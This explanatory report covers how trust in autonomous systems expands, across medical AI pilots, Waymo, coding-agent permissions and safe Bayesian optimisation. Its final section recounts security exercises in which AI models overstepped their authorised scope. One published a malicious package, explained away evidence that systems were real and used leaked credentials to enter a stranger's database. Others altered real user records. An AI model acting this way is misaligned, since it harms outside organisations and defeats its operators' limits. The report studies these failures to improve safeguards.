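The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits how the pilot can grow. It gives the company 12 months of relief from certain state rules, only for the services in its proposal. All parties must sign any amendment, so good results with skin creams don't by themselves allow the company to start prescribing pills. The company also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

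Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises federal questions, such as whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. Even if the evidence satisfies one authority, the system may still need permission from another.

### Self-driving cars and the freeway bar

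Self-driving cars have been through a longer series of stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Removing the safety driver reduces supervision on roads where the car already drives. Companies also expand where the cars drive by mapping new areas and adding new types of road.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, begins with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo treats freeways as a separate step. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas.

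Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo therefore can't run driverless tests on those freeways to gather new evidence.

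The DMV removed only the part of the trusted region where it saw the hazard, and Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the state's order didn't cover. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Paoletto reports that the California DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo had also halted freeway rides in the state earlier in the year. Lifting a restriction after a repair also enlarges the trusted region. It requires evidence about the fault that caused the restriction, such as many varied encounters with roadworks, which millions of miles on open roads don't provide.

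Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over those miles.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but even if it is exactly right, the DMV's action could still be justified, because an average over so many miles can hide a danger in a rare situation. If one mile in 10,000 passed through freeway roadworks, and Waymo's cars had ten times the human crash rate there, their total would rise only from 18 to about 18.1. Waymo also says the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so injury figures would not include it.

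The three cars on Highway 101 also illustrate why trials may not be independent. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place. Their successes can be correlated too, so a thousand trips along one familiar road may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

### How coding agents gain permissions

Utah and California decide in advance who may enlarge the trusted region, whereas a coding agent's permissions usually grow whenever its user gets tired of a prompt. If the user answers "don't ask again" after seeing a command succeed once, that single trial gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the failure rate. Almost all the assurance therefore has to come from what the user already knows about the command.

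Users often grant permissions much broader than the action that prompted them. For example, a user might watch one harmless Python script run and then allow every Python program. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had made a shell rule, and nearly all of them had one about as broad as allowing any command.

Anthropic reported that the share of users with such permission rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. None of these steps requires a minimum number of successful trials, a second person's agreement or a review date.

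Claude Code's auto mode only partly reverses this growth. It suspends the broadest rules while it runs but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Experienced users seem to replace some of the supervision they give up. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code proceed automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This resembles Utah's move from approval beforehand to review afterwards, except that the user can act during the work. It may be a sensible use of attention when the agent is editing a project, where a developer can see it going wrong and undo the last few changes. It gives little protection when a command takes effect immediately or the user has left the agent running overnight.

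### Permissions that expire

Permissions tend to outlast the need for them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excessive permissions. An unused permission causes no trouble from day to day, so nobody has a reason to remove it until an attacker or a confused agent uses it.

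When permissions expire, the trusted region shrinks unless someone acts to keep it large. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and borrows any others for a limited time. The coding agent might normally be able to read one repository, then borrow write access for 30 minutes to repair a failing build. It loses that access when the time is up or when it gives it back. The owner also sets an outer limit on what the agent can borrow.

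Borrowing a permission uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The amount used increases with the power of the permission and with repeated requests. The agent sees this amount while planning, so it can look for a way to do the task that uses less. The amount also increases as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions, such as reading untrusted text, having access to sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change something outside. In the proposal's example, an agent with one of these abilities uses 1.5 times the basic amount, and an agent with two uses three times the basic amount. The system refuses the third ability however much budget the agent has left.

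The agent may retain the contents of a confidential file after its permission to read the file ends. The system therefore keeps treating the agent as having access to sensitive data until the session ends and the agent's memory is cleared. Without this rule, an agent could read the file, give up that permission, and then get temporary permission to contact an outside website.

If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system prompts the owner to consider adding it to the baseline. Frequent requests show that the permission is useful, but the owner has to look at what the agent did with it to judge whether it is safe. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they leave open whether an agent would use the prices sensibly. But the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation, because a separate program issues and withdraws the credentials.

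Designers can also limit a permission to one task or one use. In Microsoft's redesigned agent, for example, each placeholder is valid for a single tool call. Such permissions can't accumulate, but a person or system has to grant a new one each time, which brings back some of the work that standing rules were meant to remove.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

A permission can become invalid before its expiry date. Suppose a user allows the coding agent to publish a new version of a website, then withdraws approval while the agent is still preparing the files. Withdrawing approval doesn't change the files, so a program that checks only the files will still publish them.

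*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories about such problems in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the facts the approval depended on had since changed, for example because someone had rewritten an approved script.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the permission again at the moment the action takes effect. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The service that carries out the action uses up this permission in the same operation that makes the change, so the approval cannot lapse unnoticed between the two. Guarded Commits, described earlier, applies a similar check to merging code.

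The program has to check the conditions together. Suppose a user approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The user approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. If the program checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether version 8 is current, both checks pass, even though the only remaining approval is for version 7. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

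In one experiment, agents using three leading models fixed bugs and tried to publish the results to a live system after their approval had been withdrawn. A service that checked only the files accepted all 12 attempts. With the additional check, it accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test environment they had separate permission to use, as their instructions allowed, so a refusal didn't have to end the task.

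The agents rarely discovered a withdrawn approval by themselves. In a separate set of tasks, five models mostly went ahead without authority when nobody notified them, even when they could have found the change with a tool they already had. A prompt notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two. Having the service check the approval is more dependable because the model can't skip the check, which added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

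Standing rules can work with this check. Under an "always allow" rule, the approval service can issue a new single-use permission for each action within the rule's recorded scope. If the rule covers a project's tests, for example, the service can confirm that the test files are still the ones the user approved. This would catch the colleague's new test that empties a database, but only if someone has listed the contents of those files among the facts to check. The check doesn't establish whether the user should have made the rule.

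### How fast should expansion go?

People disagree about how quickly to enlarge the trusted region because waiting and expanding can both do harm. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, allows an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for an end to the pilot. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, also urged wariness and called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

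The state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) called it a controlled test and pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but it doesn't settle whether 250 patients are enough to justify no longer requiring a physician's approval.

250 patients is a small number for so many drugs. If each patient renewed one drug and the patients were spread evenly, each drug would have about 1.3 patients, rising to 6.5 after all 1,250. In practice, common drugs would have many more patients and rare ones might have none. Results for one blood-pressure drug may be informative about another, but a physician has to judge how similar the two drugs are. The state could instead enlarge the list drug by drug, as each acquires its own record.

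Delaying an enlargement, however, leaves people without its benefits. Nolla Health argues that its system can reach people who would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or go without it. If Waymo's injury figures are right, human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over those 270 million miles for every 18 that its cars had. A regulator who counts only the harm an autonomous system causes will enlarge the trusted region too slowly. The proposed enlargement itself has to bring a benefit, though, and a lower average crash rate doesn't establish that the cars are safe around freeway roadworks.

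Restricting a system too much can also weaken its safeguards. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, the automated reviewer has blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who used it completed about 25 percent more pull requests, although busier developers may have been more likely to choose it.

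A rough calculation can help a developer decide when to stop reviewing an agent's actions. Suppose that each review costs $1 of the developer's time and always catches a failure, and that the agent has passed 500 relevant trials. The failure rate is then at most about 0.6 percent. If a failure costs $20 to undo, review saves at most 12 cents per action on average, so the developer can reasonably stop reviewing. If a failure would destroy $100,000 worth of customer records, review could save up to $600 per action on average. The cost of failure has to include losses to people other than the developer, since here the customers would lose their records while the developer saves time.

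## What happens when the assumptions behind the starting set are wrong?

Even if engineers record every trial carefully, they can cause harm if an assumption they made before the first trial is false. In safe exploration, they may list an unsafe setting as safe, or give the system a false rule for extending trust from tested settings to untested ones. Both are false-safe errors, but they cause harm in different ways.

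### A bad starting point and a bad rule

SafeOpt, the algorithm that enlarges a set of safe settings test by test, assumes its starting set is safe. Suppose engineers include a gain for the robot arm with a true score of −0.3, below the threshold of zero, perhaps because they last tried it with a lighter load. The arm will shake too much the first time it uses that gain. SafeOpt can't prevent this because it has no other evidence yet.

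The measurement can then expose the mistake, because a reading near −0.3 contradicts the claim that the score is at least zero. The engineers can then remove the gain from the list. The mistake also won't cause neighbouring settings to be certified if the rule is correct, because the rule subtracts something from a setting's score and requires the result to be at least zero. A setting that scores below zero can't meet that requirement.

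Someone still has to look for the contradiction, because SafeOpt never removes a setting from the trusted region by itself. If the starting set contains several settings, an unsafe one may go unnoticed until the algorithm tests it.

Now suppose the starting gain really is safe, with a score of 1, but the score falls faster than the engineers believe:

f(x) = 1 − 4x

The assumed Lipschitz constant for the arm is L = 2, but the true steepness is 4. Starting from a correct measurement of 1 at x = 0, the rule certifies every gain for which 1 − 2x is at least zero, up to x = 0.5. But the true score reaches zero at x = 0.25, so half of the certified interval is unsafe. At x = 0.5 the true score is −1.

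Taking smaller steps doesn't remove the error. If the arm tests a safe gain x, it measures 1 − 4x, and the rule lets it go another (1 − 4x)/2. That test therefore certifies everything up to

x + (1 − 4x)/2 = 0.5 − x

Since x is less than 0.25, this limit is always more than 0.25. A test at 0.2 certifies gains up to 0.3, and one at 0.24 certifies gains up to 0.26. Every later step uses the same false L, so even a perfect measurement of a safe gain certifies some unsafe ones.

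Two measurements can show that L is wrong before any harm occurs. A test at x = 0.1 would give a score of 0.6, a fall of 0.4 over a distance of 0.1, which is impossible if L is 2. But SafeOpt may test the far edge of the trusted region first, because its uncertainty is greatest there. Passing this check wouldn't prove that L is right, since the curve may be gentle near the start and steep further on.

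A controller's score can drop suddenly at the edge of the safe region, with little warning in measurements from the middle. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a fixed number at every step. If the number is 0.9999, the distance slowly shrinks, and if it is 1.0001, the distance grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 becomes less than 0.0001 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second.

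### The norm bound

SafeOpt needs engineers to supply a second number, B. The algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the score are valid only if the *norm* of the unknown function is below B. The norm measures how complex a function is, and it increases as the function takes larger values or changes more abruptly.

The function's norm also depends on the kernel, the formula for how closely the scores of two settings tend to agree. Suppose the score is 1 at one gain and −1 at another. If the kernel gives the two scores a correlation of 0, a function through both points must have a norm of at least 1.4. If the gains are close enough that the correlation is 0.9, the norm must be at least 4.5, because the function has to fall steeply between them.

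A higher limit B makes SafeOpt more cautious. In the version of the formula that is easiest to compute, the bounds extend B standard deviations to either side of the best estimate, plus an allowance for measurement noise. With B = 10, they are more than 10 standard deviations from the estimate.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers usually cannot derive B, the upper limit on the function's norm. An engineer who knows how quickly a motor responds can sometimes derive a limit on slope from that, but nobody has shown how to derive a limit on the norm from such knowledge. Some formulas calculate the norm from the function's exact values, which are unknown. With only a finite number of values, these formulas generally give a lower limit rather than the upper limit that safety requires, because the function might vary more between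 the measured points. Other formulas relate the norm to how strongly the function oscillates, which helps people understand the norm but doesn't give them a number.

Choosing a very large B to be safe is also difficult, because an engineer who doesn't know what values are typical can't tell whether 20 is large.

### What happened in the simulations

According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had avoided the problem by setting the bounds at a fixed number of standard deviations. Berkenkamp and colleagues used two for their drone, GoSafe used three, and another project used four. The proof of safety doesn't cover bounds chosen this way.

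Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each one, they created 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. It left those bounds in an average of 2,727 sets per function, though the number varied greatly between functions.

A wrong bound does harm only if it leads the algorithm to an unsafe setting, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They gave it a safe starting point and a correct Lipschitz constant, which left the width of the bounds as the main possible cause of failure. With bounds of two standard deviations, SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe setting in an average of 3.95 percent of runs across the 100 functions. On the worst function, it did so in 28.62 percent of 10,000 runs.

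In a separate test, the researchers replaced the shortcut with the proper formula but set B to 2.5 instead of the true value of 10. They had set the permitted chance of failure at 1 percent, or about 100 runs in 10,000, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. The average failure rate over all 100 functions was 0.859 percent, which is within the limit, but SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions. An engineer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is closer to the average or the worst.

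The table gives the results for these settings, for larger values of B, and for LoSBO, the researchers' alternative algorithm. Final performance is the margin by which the algorithm's preferred setting exceeded the safety threshold, as a percentage of the largest possible margin.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
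| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B at 10 or 20, SafeOpt made no unsafe tests, but many runs never got started. Suppose the arm's best estimate for its starting gain is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Ignoring the noise allowance, the lower bound is 0.75 if B is 2.5, zero if B is 10 and −1 if B is 20. Only the first leaves any margin for certifying a neighbour. The arm can repeat its first test to reduce the uncertainty, but halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many measurements. An over-cautious B can therefore cause a false-unsafe error that stops exploration altogether, and this happened in almost a third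 of runs even with the correct B.

Final performance stayed fairly high even when most runs never started, partly because the researchers chose starting points from the safe region around the best setting. Engineers who begin further from the best setting would lose more performance.

These functions were artificial, so the percentages don't estimate how often a real robot would be damaged. The shortcut has also had real successes, such as the drone's 30 flights without an unsafe setting, but a few successful demonstrations would be likely even if the average in the table applied to real robots. If 3.95 percent of runs are unsafe, a team that makes ten independent runs has a 67 percent chance of seeing no failure.

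### Why tuning on the real system is circular

An engineer can't safely find the right width by experimenting on the real arm, because the width is what is supposed to keep those experiments safe. If the engineer starts with two standard deviations and increases the number only after the arm does something dangerous, the arm will already have tried an unsafe gain.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant from trials has the same problem. The arm can safely measure slopes inside its starting set, but it needs the slope outside, and measuring that requires testing gains that nobody has yet certified.

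The information therefore has to come from somewhere else. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge or a detailed simulator as sources for a Lipschitz constant. If engineers use a simulator, they again have to know how closely it matches the real arm.

Tuning by trial and error is reasonable if failures do little harm. A team with a padded room and spare propellers can accept a few drone crashes and use a method designed to learn from them. SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one failure would do serious harm.

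### LoSBO: relying on slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or *LoSBO*, removes the norm from the safety rule. It requires a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on how far any measurement can be from the true score. If the arm measures a score y at setting x, a new setting x′ joins the trusted region when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's expansion rule with the same threshold h, but y − E replaces the Gaussian process's lower bound. If L and E are correct and the starting set is safe, every test is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds only with high probability.

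LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which trusted setting to test next. If that model is wrong, the search may be slow but not unsafe. Engineers can therefore adjust the width of the model's bounds during the run without affecting safety, which they can't do in SafeOpt.

LoSBO's safety rule doesn't use the kernel, which helped when the researchers gave the algorithms a kernel that assumed the function varied over distances four times too long. SafeOpt made unsafe tests even though it had the correct norm. The paper's figures for how often SafeOpt failed are inconsistent, since they give 12.57 percent of all runs but only 9.43 percent of runs on the worst function.

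LoSBO still relies on assumptions about L, E and a safe starting set. These were correct by design in the simulations, because the researchers calculated L from functions they created themselves. With the false L = 2 from the earlier example, LoSBO would make the same mistake as SafeOpt and certify gains up to 0.5.

A noise limit that is too low is also dangerous, because LoSBO relies on single readings. Suppose L = 2, E = 0.1 and the true score is 0.2, but a faulty sensor reports 0.7. LoSBO then certifies every setting within 0.3, although the true score justifies only 0.1. Later readings don't correct this, because LoSBO never removes settings from the trusted region.

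Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant L or the noise limit either. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also calls finding a limit on the slope "not trivial", but reports that engineers have used such a method to tune a car's steering controller. L's advantage over the norm is that an engineer can connect it to something physical and argue about whether it is right. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, though it did well in the simulations.

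### Estimating the norm from measurements

PACSBO uses the same norm as SafeOpt but estimates it during the run. A neural network, trained on artificial functions whose norms are known, makes a first estimate from the measurements so far. PACSBO then generates many random functions that fit the same measurements and calculates their norms. It accepts the estimate only if the estimate is at least the average of those norms plus a margin to account for the limited number of functions sampled. Otherwise it generates more functions and, if necessary, raises the estimate.

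The estimate becomes less cautious as data accumulate. In one set of examples where the true norm was 1, PACSBO required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

In another example, the true norm was 2, and the researchers gave SafeOpt and PACSBO assumptions that were too optimistic. SafeOpt kept its assumed norm of 0.4 and tested unsafe settings, while PACSBO raised its estimate and stayed safe. PACSBO also tuned a real Furuta pendulum, the balancing device used to test GoSafe, without a failure.

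PACSBO assumes that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true function's norm. The designer controls the random functions' norms by limiting the size of their coefficients. If that limit is too low and there are few measurements, the true function may be much more irregular than the random ones, and the guarantee no longer applies. The 2024 paper proved only that the norm estimate was reliable under this assumption, and left the safety of the whole algorithm for later work.

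The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues contains that proof. Its program sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions and takes a value near the top instead of the average. It also makes separate estimates for small regions around the tested settings, so a steep drop elsewhere doesn't make the arm needlessly cautious.

With the paper's settings, the proof gives 99 percent confidence that the norm estimate is high enough with probability at least 90 percent. The bounds have a further 1 percent chance of failing, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. That is a weak guarantee for a robot arm working beside a person. The method did better in a check on 200 artificial functions, where the estimate was too low for only two.

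The researchers then tested the method on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander. They trained a policy for each task, then changed the environment, for example by adding wind, so that the policy was still safe but no longer the best. Their method improved all six policies without breaking a safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limits when its norm bound was low, for example by crashing the lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the bound was high.

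The remaining assumption is that the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. But the arm's response to each gain comes from its motors and joints, not from the program's random generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to having a way to draw samples from nature, which nobody has. They argue that making this assumption is still better than guessing the norm before the first test, because the estimate can change as measurements arrive. Their 2026 method, described earlier, depends on a similar assumption.

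Other recent work still takes the norm as given. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many more kinds of measurement noise but assumes that the norm is known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known limit on the norm and a policy that is safe in every environment within that limit.

### Accepting a set rate of violations

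*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes a method that allows some unsafe tests instead of trying to avoid them all. The user chooses an acceptable rate of unsafe tests, such as 10 percent, and the program keeps the actual rate at or below it. To do this, the program uses *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that adjust a model's margin of error according to how often the model has been wrong.

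The program keeps a running number, the excess, which rises after an unsafe test and falls after a safe one:

new excess = old excess + η × (e − a)

Here e is 1 if the latest test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, a is a target slightly stricter than the user's limit, and η sets how strongly the program reacts. The excess determines how many standard deviations of margin the program requires. When the excess is zero or lower, the program requires no margin and trusts any setting that is safe according to its best estimate. When the excess is 1 or more, the required margin is infinite, so the program trusts only the starting set.

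Suppose the user allows 30 percent of 50 tests to be unsafe, η is 2 and the excess starts at zero. The formula for the stricter target gives a ≈ 0.276. One unsafe test raises the excess to about 1.45, so the next test must come from the starting set. If that test is safe, the excess falls to 0.90, and the program requires a margin of 1.6 standard deviations. After another safe test, the excess falls to 0.35 and the margin to 0.45 standard deviations.

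The limit holds for any safety function, because the program can always return to the starting set when it has made too many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem with a 30 percent limit and a badly chosen kernel. It stayed within the limit throughout, while SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, exceeded 30 percent for a substantial part of the run.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a violation does. A 30 percent limit over 50 tests permits 15 unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to film recommendations, where a violation is a film the user rates below 4 out of 5, and people can tolerate a few of those. The same rate would be unacceptable for a robot arm that might injure someone. The method also counts every violation equally, so a slight wobble uses up as much of the allowance as a collision.

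The program has to determine whether each test was safe. If the measurements are noisy, the user has to supply a limit on how likely large errors are, or estimate one from samples of the noise. The program then counts a test as unsafe unless its score exceeds the threshold by a margin, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

The method still assumes that the starting set is safe. If the only starting setting is unsafe, returning to it causes another violation, which raises the excess further, and the program keeps choosing that setting.

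## How does a false starting assumption spread through an agent's run?

If SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant is wrong, the algorithm repeats the same error at every step, but the error doesn't change its measurements. A language-model agent also has to interpret what it observes. If its instructions contain a false statement, the agent may interpret later evidence to fit that statement, including evidence that should have corrected it.

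This happened in security exercises in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a longer assessment of the models' behaviour.

### Four exercises with an unnoticed internet connection

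The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block such work. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments.

In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. That omission would have been harmless without internet access, because every system the models could find would have belonged to the exercise.

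In three of the incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it got stuck. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, then discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its target by accidentally giving it another machine's network address.

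### From a false boundary to a stranger's database

The fourth model, Claude Mythos 5, caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. Within about 30 actions of a 1,881-action run, it had reached the real internet. It had also read that someone at the fictional company would install a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name.

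Mythos 5 did notice the danger. Anthropic quotes its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates, which were genuine. It also cited the computers' clocks, which correctly gave the year as 2026.

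After that, the model treated most new evidence as part of the simulation. It took more than a thousand further actions to get the package onto the registry. When real computers began to install the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check for malicious code. One company's scanner had access to working credentials and apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The package sent those credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database.

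When Mythos 5 published the package, it hadn't chosen this company as a target and had no information that the company existed. The attack on the company's database succeeded only because two assumptions were both false. Anthropic and Irregular assumed that nothing in the exercise could reach the internet. The security company, which had no contact with them, assumed that its scanner could safely install whatever the registry offered.

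### How the models reacted to signs of reality

| Model | How it described the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to give up, then took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records until the site stopped responding |
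| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published the package and used the leaked credentials |
| Internal research model | A complete replica of the internet, and later a real company | Broke into one outside system, then stopped |

Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong about having permission. Anthropic paused copies of the run at different points and questioned the model. In 89 percent of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75 percent it said it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it didn't have permission. But when they replayed key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted only 1.5 percent of the time.

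Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it explained away. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1 percent as signs of the real internet, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

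As the run went on, Mythos 5 also acknowledged less often that its actions might affect the real world. It did so in up to 88 percent of its answers shortly after committing to publish the package, in about 15 percent by action 250, and in almost none when it published the package. At one early point, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 percent and carried on.

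The internal research model made the most effort to find out whether the internet was real. It ran tests and reasoned at length, but it reached the wrong conclusion. In its reasoning, it treated 31 percent of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy judged 66 percent to be real. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

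### What changed their behaviour

These runs differed in too many ways to show what caused each reaction. To test possible causes, Anthropic used *resampling*, in which researchers return to a point in a recorded run, edit what the model has seen, and let it continue many times.

Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of continuations, as it had without the new evidence. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of continuations.

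Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before choosing an action. That rate fell to 55 percent if the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40 percent after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it.

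Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about permission. It had already accepted that the company was real, so added proof that the company was a long-established business made little difference. The model acted against the company in 69 percent of the unedited continuations and 67 percent of those with the proof. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only involved reading information. When the operator told the model that access was prohibited, it stopped completely.

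The internal research model's decision to stop was unusual. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the model tends to make the same choice each time, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

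Resampling has limits as evidence because the edited runs may not resemble a real environment, and they begin after the model has already taken some questionable steps. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results, because people couldn't check them all. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the individual percentages.

### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

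To see how newer models would behave from the start, Anthropic built simulated exercises where a model could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

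The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but models did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Opus 4.6, an older model, caused severe harm in 21 percent of runs, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a trend.

The percentages don't estimate how often these models would cause harm in ordinary work. Another model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they described the environment as simulated. They were right this time, unlike in the original incidents, so their behaviour was more excusable.

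An agent can't always tell a simulation from the real world, so believing it is in a simulation is a weak excuse for harmful actions. If it treats those actions as acceptable whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake, its safety depends on never mistaking a real environment for a simulated one.

### Was the environment or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had received false information, and Anthropic considered it arguably reasonable for them to think the systems they found were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped by itself.

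By September, Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Measurements of the models' internal activity weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

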